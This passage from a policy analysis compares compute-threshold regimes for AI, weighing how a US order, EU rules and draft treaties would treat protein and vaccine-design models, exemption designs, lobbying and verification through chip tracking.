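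| DeepSeek-V3, language, about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No duty | General-purpose, but not presumed to pose systemic risk | Banned without an exemption | RT-1 or RT-2 |

The order covered ESM3 but not DeepSeek-V3, which took almost three times as much compute. The EU rules do the reverse. Neither result is a mistake, because the order's lower threshold was meant to catch biological hazards, while the EU's rules for models are meant for general-purpose ones. But anyone who relied on only one would miss one of the two kinds of model that a combined regime is supposed to cover.

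ESM3 exceeds the treaty's cap by only 7%, about as much as the error from the usual shortcut for estimating training compute. EvolutionaryScale could have avoided the ban by training on about 7% less data, probably with little effect on the model. A model just under the cap is therefore unlikely to be noticeably safer than one just over it.

Aguirre's tiers are the hardest to apply to protein models. Keep The Future Human counts the ability to learn new tasks towards generality, so officials might decide that ESM3 was strong in generality as well as intelligence. ESM3 would then move to RT-2, and its developers would have to register it before training. The scheme would give a government much the same early notice as the order did, without mentioning biology.

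How training compute is calculated can determine whether a model near a threshold exceeds it, as a disagreement about AlphaFold 3 shows. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025), a white paper from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, puts the model's training compute at 1.38 × 10²³ FLOP, above the order's biology threshold. That figure matches the total if the chips ran at peak speed throughout training. At a more realistic 40% of peak speed, AlphaFold 3 falls below the threshold.

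Rivera's main point holds with either figure. RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins, took only 2.14 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train, and Rivera thinks that designing proteins could create more hazards than predicting their structures. Epoch AI also found that the top protein language models use about ten times as much training compute as the top specialised protein models. A single threshold for all biology models will therefore tend to select them by their design as well as their danger.

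### Two tests for a combined regime

A hypothetical vaccine-design model is trained from scratch with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on protein sequences, including those of dangerous viruses. It cannot read or write ordinary language. The regime in this example caps general models at 10²⁴ FLOP and requires reports on biological models trained with at least 10²³ FLOP.

Leaving out the hazardous data would not solve the problem. Rivera notes that data linking viral genomes to disease severity could help someone create a more dangerous pathogen, but is also critical for developing vaccines and treatments. Some biosecurity researchers already include vaccine design among the activities worth watching. Epoch AI adapted the categories in its 2026 survey from a risk index for biological tools, and one category covers vaccine design and models of the immune system.

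A good regime should let someone build this model if its benefits justify the risk, and should make sure that a biosecurity expert reviews it. More generally, developers should never be able to lighten their duties by adding hazardous data, because that would reward behaviour the regime ought to discourage.

The treaty's exemption for medical technology could fail if the developer of a general language model above the cap added virus and protein data, presented the result as an assistant for vaccine research, and applied for the exemption. The order did not have this weakness, because adding biological sequences could only bring a model closer to the lower threshold. But a developer could take a model out of the order's biology category by adding enough harmless text. The EU's language test has a related weakness. If a developer replaced a model's training text with protein sequences until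 it could no longer generate language, the rules for general-purpose models would normally no longer cover the model at all.

The table applies both tests to four possible designs.

| Design | Vaccine model at 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Can adding hazardous data lighten a duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tracks for misuse and loss of control | Allowed, with reports, tests and controls on access | No, if tested abilities decide whether a model is narrow |
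| Exemption from the cap only after biological review | Allowed if the reviewers agree | No, if hazardous data always triggers the review |
| List of exempt fields that leaves out biology | Banned | No, if hazardous data cancels the exemption |
| Same thresholds for every field | Banned | No, because data makes no difference |

### Separate tracks

With separate tracks, officials would assess a model's loss-of-control risk and misuse risk independently, and an exemption on one track would not affect its duties on the other. To judge loss-of-control risk, they would test whether the model could use language, write software or act on its own. The vaccine model could do none of these, so it would be exempt from the cap. To judge misuse risk, they would look at its training data and biological abilities, and could require reports, further tests and restrictions on access.

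Adding hazardous data could then only increase a developer's duties, as long as officials judged how narrow a model is by what it can do. If they judged it by the share of biological data, adding virus sequences would make a mixed model look more specialised, and the loophole would return.

The misuse track would also need a precise list of hazardous sequences. About 2% of the entries in UniProtKB, a standard protein database, are viral, according to Epoch AI's earlier survey. A duty triggered by training on any viral protein would cover almost every model trained on the full database, and most of those models would not concern a biosecurity official.

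This design reflects the reasons for both adjustments better than the other three do. Its main drawback is that it needs two kinds of expertise and two sets of tests.

### Exemption after biological review

A simpler version would leave the cap in place for everyone and require a biosecurity review before any biological model could exceed it. The treaty could accommodate this with little redrafting. It already allows exemptions for activities that the Director-General "deemed safe", without specifying which risks to consider. Its technical body has divisions for chips, research controls and legal compliance but none for biology. The Director-General can create one.

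Reviewers would have trouble deciding what counts as safe. Scholefield and colleagues describe Luca Righetti's argument that a model is probably safe in a given respect if it cannot do the dangerous task, but is not necessarily dangerous if it can. The vaccine model would probably do well on tests of dangerous abilities, because predicting how a virus might change is part of its job. Reviewers would therefore have to consider who could use the model and how its developers would protect the weights. They would also have few earlier assessments to draw on, since Epoch AI's 2026 survey of 1,196 models found documented risk assessments for only 2.5% of them.

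The outcome could depend on who bears the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that policymakers will need convincing evidence of danger before they intervene, while Miotti and Wasil would make developers provide evidence of safety. The developer seems the right party to bear the burden for a model well above a cap and trained on dangerous viruses, but the same requirement could end a small academic model's development.

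A pandemic would be the hardest case for this design, because a slow review could delay a vaccine. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that a treaty let countries withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. A government that needed the vaccine model and could not get it approved would have a strong reason to withdraw. The MIRI draft might prevent this, because its Director-General can change the FLOP thresholds immediately if inaction would pose a security risk. The change expires after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. This power is probably meant for lowering thresholds, but the wording also permits raising them. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100 chips could train the vaccine model in about six days, well within the 30-day limit.

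The review would miss hazardous models below the cap. Under the treaty, inspectors would at least see the training data for every run above 10²² FLOP and could refer suspicious runs to the biologists, but they would not see smaller runs, such as RFdiffusion's.

### Exempt lists and uniform thresholds

A list of exempt fields that left out biology would be the easiest to administer, because officials could exempt weather forecasting and materials science without considering pathogens. The fast track in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill was close to this, since none of its examples was biological.

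Such a list would currently help almost nobody, since the only specialised models known to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP are biological. It would ban the vaccine model and exempt models that would not have reached the cap anyway. It might still be worth having in case weather models grow.

Uniform thresholds avoid arguments about categories but handle the vaccine model badly because they ignore its training data. A cap at 10²⁴ FLOP would ban the model even if it were harmless, and Aguirre's cap at 10²⁷ would allow it even if it were dangerous.

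This design is more attractive if other rules deal with biology. Sastry and colleagues think compute rules suit risks from a few very large general models. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) considers them impractical for most biological tools, which need far less compute. Rivera would replace compute thresholds with thresholds for dangerous abilities, and would require a review before any project likely to produce a model with those abilities gets a federal grant. A grant review could cover small models that no workable compute threshold would catch, but not privately funded ones.

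Anyone who accepts these arguments could keep one high compute cap for loss of control and regulate biology through data, abilities and access. This would resemble separate tracks, except that the biological track would not depend on compute. If the cap were as low as 10²⁴ FLOP, the vaccine model would still need an exemption.

### Proposals that come close

None of the proposals discussed here combines a lower reporting threshold for biology with a higher cap for narrow science. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, comes closest to separate tracks. Its chapter on prevention covers general-purpose models, biological data and biological tools in different parts.

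The Belfer Center's summary recommends a federal framework for AI models and automated laboratories that exceed compute and biological capability thresholds "independently or when combined". Counting combinations is useful because a protein model and a robotic laboratory might each be unremarkable alone. The framework would require biosecurity tests before deployment and monitoring for misuse afterwards. Developers who adopted audits and other safeguards could receive tax credits, protection from some liability and priority access to government test facilities. These incentives could offset some of the burden on useful science, but the framework doesn't propose a cap, so they are not exemptions from one.

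A regime could also let only an international laboratory train the largest models. Scholefield and colleagues review two such proposals. Tolga Bilge would reserve training above 10²³ FLOP for a joint laboratory, and Miotti and Wasil would set the line at 10²⁴. The laboratory could train the vaccine model with its own biosecurity staff and keep control of the weights, so no private developer would need an exemption. However, scientists would have to compete for the laboratory's time, and governments might disagree about whose projects came first. Bilge would also ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a much larger successor to the vaccine model would still need an exemption.

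### Complexity

Separate rules for reporting and prohibition, with adjustments for different fields, would be harder to follow than a single threshold, and a small laboratory with no duties under them might still need a lawyer to confirm that.

Most developers could quickly find out which rules apply to them. Epoch AI's 2026 survey found compute estimates for only a minority of its models, but those ranged from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP, so few models would come near a cap. A short form could ask how much compute a developer planned to use, whether the data included any listed sequences, and whether the model could use language or act on its own. Anyone below the compute thresholds with no listed data could stop there.

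The number of covered models also seems unlikely to rise as fast as it once might have. Villalobos and Atanasov report in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* that the number of biological models grew rapidly from 2017 to 2021 and then slowed notably, though cheaper chips will still allow more laboratories to reach the threshold.

### Lobbying over categories

Every exemption gives companies a reason to argue about its boundaries. Finke expects that companies with money at stake would work to satisfy the conditions for relaxing a treaty, whatever the purpose of those conditions, and that others might try to keep the restrictions in place after they had stopped being useful. Similarly, a company with a large general model would want an exemption for medical technology to define the term broadly, while a company that already had an exemption might prefer a narrow definition that kept out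 competitors.

A company gains far more by avoiding a cap than by avoiding a reporting requirement, so definitions can be fairly loose for reporting but need to be strict for exemptions from a cap.

Strict conditions also have a drawback. Finke points out that conditions which are easy to verify tend to be less accurate. "Cannot generate language" is easy to check, but would exclude a useful medical model that reads patients' notes. "Poses no loss-of-control risk" is closer to the cap's purpose, but is much more open to dispute. For a ban, the cruder condition seems better, because a mistaken exemption could defeat that purpose.

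Exemptions could also expire after a few years unless the agency renewed them. A company that had won a generous definition would then have to defend it again with evidence of what its models could do. Finke's preferred treaty would similarly last for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing it.

### Weak verification

The most serious practical objection is that nobody could check whether developers obeyed the lower thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* divides enforcement into preventing violations on monitored chips, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. It concludes that finding hidden chips is the first of these to become impossible as thresholds fall. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. Sixteen H100s could train a model past the 10²³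 biology threshold in under three months.

This matters less than it seems for a reporting rule, whose main purpose is to notify officials of models from ordinary laboratories, most of which intend to publish their work. A group secretly building a weapon would not report it, and the government would need intelligence agencies and controls on biological materials to stop it.

Enforcing any cap, even a low one, would require much better verification. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day, so satellites alone could not enforce the treaty. Governments would have to trace chips through sales records and inspections. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. The remaining 4.5 million are plenty for a hidden project. Exemptions for science would not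 make verification harder, because exempt developers would train in declared facilities under inspection.

Inspection is riskier in biology. The MIRI draft lets the technical body share information about declared training runs with the United States and China. This might expose trade secrets in the case of a weather model, but for the vaccine model it could spread knowledge about dangerous viruses. The version on If Anyone Builds It is safer because the agency would keep such information to itself unless it found a violation. A combined regime would benefit from adopting that rule and letting only a few vetted biologists examine hazardous data.

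Finally, a developer could get an exemption for a model trained on harmless data and add the hazardous data later. Rivera reports that soon after the release of Evo, an earlier model in the Evo 2 family, other researchers trained it on the kinds of virus its developers had left out. About a fifth of the models in Epoch AI's 2026 survey are adaptations of existing ones. To stop developers from avoiding review this way, the regime would have to apply its biological duties whenever someone adds listed data to a model, however little compute they use. Regulators could enforce that rule against known laboratories and companies, but not against everyone who had downloaded the weights.
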